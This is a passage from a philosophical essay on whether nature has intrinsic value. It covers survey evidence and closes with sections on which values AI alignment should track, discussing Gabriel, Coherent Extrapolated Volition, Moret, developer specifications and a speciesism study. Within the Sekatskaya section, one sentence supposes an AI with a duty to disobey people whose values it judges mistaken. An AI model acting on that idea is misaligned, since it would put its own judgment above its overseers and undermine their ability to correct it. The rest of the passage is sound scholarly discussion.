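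A pragmatist can answer that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. We already know that enslaved people matter for their own sakes, but critics deny that species do. This is fair, but the example also shows that, in practice, arguments from self-interest fail when the facts change. Many economic historians have concluded that slavery in the American South was profitable. If they are right, Lincoln's imaginary argument would have been a bad one. Likewise, a case for preserving a forest that depends on its economic benefits could fail if someone finds a more profitable use for the land.

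Warwick Fox, an environmental philosopher whom Callicott quotes, argues that recognising nature's intrinsic value would shift the burden of justification. If nature is only instrumentally valuable, he says, people may interfere with it for any reason, and objectors must show that leaving it alone would be more useful. If it is intrinsically valuable, those who want to interfere must give a sufficient justification. Callicott applies this to timber companies, which can start cutting unless environmentalists get a court to stop them. If the burden were reversed, the companies would have to go to court before felling an old-growth forest.

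Fox does not think intrinsic value makes anything inviolable. People have intrinsic value, and courts still imprison them, but only after a trial. Vucetich and colleagues similarly say that if a bear has intrinsic value, killing it may still be right, but only for a compelling reason.

Fox overstates the contrast, however. My neighbour's car has only instrumental value, but I still need a good reason to smash it, because it matters to my neighbour. Governments can also reverse the burden of proof for the sake of people. They make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and they could require timber companies to show that felling a forest will not harm anyone. Intrinsic value adds only the need to justify harm when no human interest is at stake, as with the last man or an insect that nobody will miss. It doesn't determine how good the justification has to be, so a court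 that recognised a forest's intrinsic value might still accept the need for timber as a reason to fell it.

Callicott's *The Pragmatic Power and Promise of Theoretical Environmental Ethics* (2002) denies that arguing about intrinsic value has kept environmental philosophers from influencing policy. Vucetich and colleagues note that the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity refers to the intrinsic value of biological diversity, and that Ecuador's constitution and laws elsewhere contain similar provisions. It is harder to show that such statements have changed what governments do.

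### Relational values

Another way to avoid the dispute is to add a category of value. The *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (2022) from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research, lists "relational" values alongside instrumental and intrinsic ones. Relational values concern people's relationships with nature, and with one another through nature. Examples include a sense of belonging to a place, or a duty to care for land that one's grandparents farmed.

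Researchers have paid these values little attention. Scimex's *Failure to value nature properly has led to the global biodiversity crisis* reported that 74% of the valuation studies in the assessment focused on instrumental values, 20% on intrinsic values and 6% on relational ones. These percentages reflect what researchers chose to measure, which may be quite different from how people value nature.

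If relational values are a third kind of value, it is not because they fall between means and ends. Anything valuable is valuable either solely as a means or at least partly in some other way, and this leaves no gap to fill. The category seems instead to group together several things that people can value:

- The benefits of a relationship. CIFOR, a forestry research organisation, describes relational values as those that may matter to people's well-being "in immaterial ways". A walk that relieves loneliness is an example, and its value is human value in the sense of claim (a), that the judgement is about human benefit.
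- The relationship itself. A family may want to go on farming its valley as an end, even if they would be happier elsewhere.
- The thing on the other side of the relationship. The Whanganui River is an example, for people who regard it as an ancestor.

To tell these apart, we can ask what people would want if the relationship had to end. Suppose the family must leave the valley forever. If they no longer mind what happens to it, they valued living there. If they still hope it stays wild, they seem to value the valley too. The valley being irreplaceable is not enough to show this, because a memento can be irreplaceable too.

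So relational values are partly human values acknowledged as such and partly non-instrumental values that rest on a thing's relations. The label is useful because the old choice between "useful to people" and "valuable regardless of people" left out much of what people say about places they love. But it can hide the disagreement it was meant to resolve. *Conceptualizing Irreconcilable Disagreements in the Nature Futures Framework* (Woodhouse 2026) discusses a planning tool, adopted by IPBES, that shows the three ways of valuing nature as the corners of a triangle. A planner can trade them off by choosing a point near the middle. But if one person thinks a species matters for its own sake and another thinks it has no such value, they disagree about whether the value exists, not just about which point to choose.

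*A Five-Culture Validation of the Environmental Value-Bases Scale* (2025) analysed answers to questions about the three kinds of value from 2,618 people in parts of Japan, Taiwan, Italy, France and the United States. A model with three separate factors fitted the answers better than models with one or two. This is evidence that people distinguish the reasons in the questionnaire, but it can't show that there are three basic kinds of value. The questions also don't match the philosophical categories very well. Someone who values ecosystems only for clean water could agree with an item meant to measure intrinsic value, that plants and animals are important "because they are parts of a thriving ecosystem".

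### How many people believe that nature has intrinsic value

Vucetich and colleagues found that most of the questions earlier surveys had used to identify people with human-centred views could misclassify respondents. For example, someone who cares about nature only for people's sake can still say that the destruction of natural environments makes her sad. A subtler example is the statement that wildlife "would have value even if there were no people around", which mixes up the source of value with its object. A person who loves wildlife for its own sake might disagree because she thinks all value comes from human attitudes, and the researchers would then wrongly count her as human-centred.

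They preferred two statements from a 2009 postal survey in Ohio:

- "Wildlife have inherent value, above and beyond their utility to people."
- "Wildlife are only valuable if people get to utilize them in some way."

People rated each statement from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The researchers reversed the scores for the second statement, averaged the two, and divided people into those who believed in intrinsic value and those who did not or were ambivalent. The Conversation's *Does nature have value beyond what it provides humans?*, by researchers involved in the survey, reports that more than 82% of Ohioans believed in intrinsic value. It also reports a figure of 81% from a nationally representative survey, but does not give the wording of the question. Belief was common among both hunters and non-hunters, and exceeded 90% among Ohioans who strongly identified as conservationists.

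These figures are probably somewhat too high. Most of the roughly 9,400 households sampled are missing from the results, which represent more than 2,700, and people who like wildlife may have been more willing to reply. The statements are also imperfect. Someone who takes "utility" to mean meat and fur might agree that wildlife has value beyond utility, but be thinking of the pleasure of watching deer. Still, the results count against the view that only a few philosophers and activists think animals matter for their own sakes. We can learn little from them about how people value plants or caves, since the statements were about wildlife, and nothing about whether people think this value is independent of all attitudes.

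More recent surveys have used different questions. In 2018, researchers surveyed nearly 45,000 people across all 50 American states. Ohio State University reported that 28% were "traditionalists", who think animals exist for people's benefit, and 35% were "mutualists", who see wildlife more as fellow members of a community. In the western states, the traditionalists' share had fallen by 5.7 percent since 2004, and in California it fell from 28% to 18%. The researchers did not ask about intrinsic value directly, and the categories do not match it exactly, since a hunter may think that people are entitled to use deer and also that deer matter for their own sakes.

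*A Flexible Inventory of Survey Items for Environmental Concepts* (2024) tested 85 new statements on 449 American adults. The study was designed to improve the questions, not to estimate how many people hold each belief. One finding supports Light. The belief that nature matters for more than its benefits to humans only weakly predicted people's environmental attitudes and behaviour, whereas the belief that nature is sacred predicted both better. In Ohio, too, believing in the intrinsic value of wildlife was only weakly related to whether people thought it acceptable to kill a troublesome bear.

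But Light advised appealing to human benefits instead, and the evidence for that is no better. *A Five-Culture Validation* reviews studies in which valuing nature for its benefits to people was at best an inconsistent predictor of environmentally friendly behaviour, and was sometimes associated with less of it. Valuing nature for its own sake was a better predictor in most of them, but in the one earlier study that also measured relational values, those predicted behaviour best. These findings are correlations between people's reasons and their behaviour. To find out which argument persuades people, researchers would have to give different arguments to similar groups and see what they do.

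Vucetich and colleagues suggest another reason why widespread belief in intrinsic value might have so little effect. Many people may be persuaded by arguments from intrinsic value but avoid using them in public because they think hardly anyone else is persuaded. In 2015, they noted that nobody had yet done the research needed to test this.

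## Whose values an AI system should track

Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide what standard a system's behaviour should meet. They call making it meet that standard "alignment", and usually describe the goal as alignment with human values. Some writers on AI have asked whether this goal leaves out animals and the natural world, and whether it matters for alignment if some values do not depend on humans.

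### Alignment with beliefs about value

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Revealed preferences are the ones people show in their behaviour, and informed preferences are the ones they would have if they were rational and knew the facts.

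People's behaviour would be a poor guide to the value of an unvisited cave. As Gabriel notes, behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices that people really face, and few people ever have to choose between a cave and something else they want. If a system promotes interests instead, someone has to decide whose interests count, including whether those of other sentient creatures do. Such a system may also overlook considerations that are not interests, such as the intrinsic value of the environment. Gabriel thinks a system that follows moral principles could take this value into account.

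Gabriel describes values as, roughly, facts about what is good or bad, and acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. But he thinks the disagreement matters little in practice, because designers can align a system only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. Designers might use people's beliefs because those beliefs track real values. Even if they don't, shared moral beliefs help people cooperate, and a system that follows them is less likely to serve malicious goals. Gabriel concludes that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to identify the true moral theory.

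Gabriel is right that nobody can put value itself into a computer, but people are in the same position. A doctor can act only on her beliefs about what is wrong with a patient, yet she is trying to cure the illness, not to satisfy her beliefs. So Gabriel's point does not show that value is only what people believe it to be. Metaethics also keeps some practical importance. If beliefs about the value of caves are evidence of something else, a system should check whether they rest on mistakes and give less weight to careless ones. If the system should track the beliefs themselves, it only needs to represent them accurately.

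### Theories based on subjects and on objects

*Nonhuman Value*, a survey from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022), divides moral theories into two types. Subject-based theories start from the views of moral subjects, beings that can hold moral views. Such a theory must decide which subjects to include, how to find out what they think, and what to do when they disagree. Democracy does this by letting adult citizens vote and counting the votes. Object-based theories hold that something is valuable regardless of how much any subject values it. A follower of Jeremy Bentham, for instance, may say that suffering is bad and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken.

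On an object-based theory, a cave matters only if it is, or has, something the theory counts as valuable. The survey's list includes life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems, diversity and aesthetic quality, and also the view that everything has intrinsic value. A lifeless crystal cave could therefore matter because it is beautiful, or because everything matters. On a subject-based theory, the cave matters if the subjects that the theory includes value it.

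Owe and colleagues acknowledge that the line between subject-based and object-based theories is blurry, since people who defend object-based theories are subjects, and a voter may hold an object-based view. They also distinguish two layers of value in subject-based theories. The first is the satisfaction of the subjects' views, whatever those views are. The second is whatever the subjects value for its own sake, which could be ecosystems or handkerchiefs. They think we can reasonably call the second layer either intrinsic or extrinsic value.

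The choice could matter a lot for a system that can influence what people want. If only the first layer counts, protecting the cave seems no better than persuading everyone who loves it to stop caring, as long as nobody's views end up frustrated. If the second layer counts too, destroying the cave is a loss while somebody still values it, but the system could remove that objection by changing people's minds first. An object-based theory that includes the cave avoids this problem.

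This classification is separate from the division between realists and anti-realists. A realist can hold a subject-based theory if she thinks it is an objective fact that we ought to satisfy people's views. An expressivist can hold an object-based theory, because she may accept norms that require everyone to protect caves, including people who don't care about them.

### What humans would want on reflection

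*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) is the best-known subject-based proposal for a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. It suggests that the system should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and should act only where people's wishes, developed in this way, largely agreed.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who wants to help Fred should give him box B. The full proposal applies the same reasoning to moral questions. The system would model how each person's wishes would change with more knowledge, more time to think and more contact with other people, and then look for agreement. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference held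 by 60%.

The proposal resembles the theories on which value depends on what people would favour under ideal conditions, and its metaethics is close to the rigidified definition. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, what is right for a given speaker at a given time is what that person's extrapolated volition picks out. But what is right does not vary with the person's brain state in the situation being discussed, so murder would still be wrong if people came to want it. This is not moral realism by Schwenkenbecher and Rubin's definition, because an idealised judge still determines what is right.

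Someone could support Yudkowsky's proposal without accepting this metaethics. He wrote in 2004 that the collective result would have "no moral authority", and that he would not be obliged to change his own opinions to match it. He saw the proposal mainly as a way for programmers to avoid imposing their values on everyone else.

One correspondent worried that a majority might override rights that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. Yudkowsky answered that a system could learn about such rights only by asking the people who believe in them, because the rights are not recorded anywhere else. A realist can accept this as a claim about where a system must look for evidence. It does not follow that people's beliefs make the rights real, or that a right disappears if the majority fails to recognise it.

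### Adding animals to those who count

Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating only the wishes of existing humans, who could then decide whether to include chimpanzees. Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that this is unfair to animals and to any digital minds that can feel. He compares the proposal to a system that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive of the company that built it. The chief executive might turn out to care about everybody after enough reflection, but nobody else would want to rely on that. Animals would have to rely on human goodwill, which Moret thinks factory farming gives us reason to doubt.

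He therefore proposes that a superintelligence should follow what all sentient beings would want under ideal conditions. The system would count any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and add new beings as they come into existence. It would not count minds that it might create in future, because if it did, it could fill the world with very easily pleased minds whose wishes would outweigh everyone else's.

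Arbital suggests that animals might be safe even if only humans count. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small minority who strongly objected could be enough to prevent it. This is plausible for deliberate cruelty, but less reassuring for harm that people hardly notice, such as the suffering of wild animals that settlers might take to other planets, which is one of Moret's main concerns.

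It is also unclear what extrapolating an animal's wishes would involve. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel would want if it could reflect as well as a person. He thinks its ordinary wish to avoid suffering gives the system a starting point. But a squirrel with opinions about the future of the world would be so unlike a real one that it may be simpler to ask what is good for squirrels as they are.

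### Advice about a quarry

Suppose a company asks an AI system whether to open a quarry. The quarry would bring jobs to a nearby town but destroy a sealed crystal cave. Surveyors have detected the cave with instruments, but nobody will ever enter it. Nothing lives in the cave, though birds and lizards live on the hillside above it. The system's advice would depend on which values it tracks.

| Target | Recommendation |
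|---|---|
| Present human preferences | Open the quarry, unless enough people want the cave left alone |
| Idealised human values | Wait if many people would object on reflection, and otherwise open it |
| The interests of all sentient beings | Open it if the benefits to people outweigh the harm to the animals on the hillside |
| Stance-independent value, if there is any | Leave the cave alone if it has enough value of its own to outweigh the benefits of the quarry |

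The second recommendation is partly guesswork, because Yudkowsky designed his proposal for a superintelligence, not an adviser, and discouraged speculation about its results. But he said the system should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. The same reasoning favours sparing the cave, since people can open a quarry later but cannot restore the crystals.

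The second and third targets differ in who counts. Moret says his proposal is compatible with both realism and anti-realism, and a realist or an expressivist could support either target. Counting animals helps the lizards but not the cave, which has no interests. Under Moret's proposal, the cave would matter only if some sentient being wanted it preserved or benefited from it.

The disagreement about the fourth target is partly about which things are valuable, not only about metaethics. A realist like Ross, who would say the cave has no value of its own, could agree with the third recommendation, and even Moore thought the value of unseen beauty was negligible.

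The metaethical disagreement is clearest if every sentient being, after full reflection, would want the quarry. A realist can say that they might all be wrong about the cave, but someone who thinks that value consists in what they would want under those conditions can't. An expressivist who loves caves can also call their choice wrong, though not in the realist's sense. Neither an AI system nor a geologist could tell whether they were wrong by observing the cave.

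### Whether a system could come to share our values

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers whether AI systems might come to share human values without anyone forcing them to. One of the two possible grounds she identifies is moral realism. If it is true, humans and machines might discover the same moral truths, just as they can prove the same theorems. Sekatskaya thinks there would then be a decent chance of agreement, but not a certainty, because we still wouldn't know what the truths are or how anyone discovers them. A system that discovered them might also have a duty to disobey people whose values were mistaken.

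The other ground is convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies because both live in water, and social beings might similarly arrive at the same norms because they all need to cooperate. For example, any group without a rule against killing its own members would probably die out. Such norms could be stable and widely shared even if no moral facts exist independently of all agents.

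If the cave has stance-independent value, a system that reasoned well might conclude that quarrying it was wrong even though people had never thought so. Convergence gives much less reason to expect this, because nobody needs to cooperate with a cave. Sekatskaya notes that humans have extended their moral concern to animals, and a system could inherit this tendency from human writing. But it would be learning from particular human traditions, and the need to cooperate would not explain why every intelligent being should care about crystals.

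### What developers ask for and how models answer

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 leaves the metaethical question open. It uses words such as "good" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct metaethics gives them, and allows that ethics may depend on attitudes or culture. Anthropic hopes that Claude can try to be good without settling this first, as people do. It wants Claude to weigh the interests of non-human beings that matter morally, among other considerations. It also asks Claude to respect what it inherits and cannot replace, including in the natural world. This could count in favour of the cave, although the constitution does not claim that such things have value independent of everyone's attitudes.

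OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, puts more emphasis on people. The versions from late 2025 treat human safety and human rights as paramount. Under them, models should present the strongest case for each significant view on disputed questions, but say clearly that violations of basic human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. Treating slavery as wrong everywhere does not commit OpenAI to moral realism. A model that followed the Spec would probably explain the arguments for and against the quarry and leave the decision to the company considering it.

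AI models may not behave as their developers ask. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues tested how language models judge the treatment of animals. On a test of 1,003 items, the models usually recognised statements that discriminate by species but rarely called them wrong. On psychological questionnaires, they expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than human participants did, but when they had to choose, they were more likely than people to save one human rather than several animals.

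The researchers tentatively suggest that the models responded more to mental capacity than to species. When a human and an animal were described as equally capable, the models showed no preference for the human, and they tended to favour an animal described as more capable. Developers have released many newer models since the study. But if the researchers are right, the models they tested were not simply reproducing the preferences of the people in the study, and a standard based on mental capacity would give no weight to a cave.
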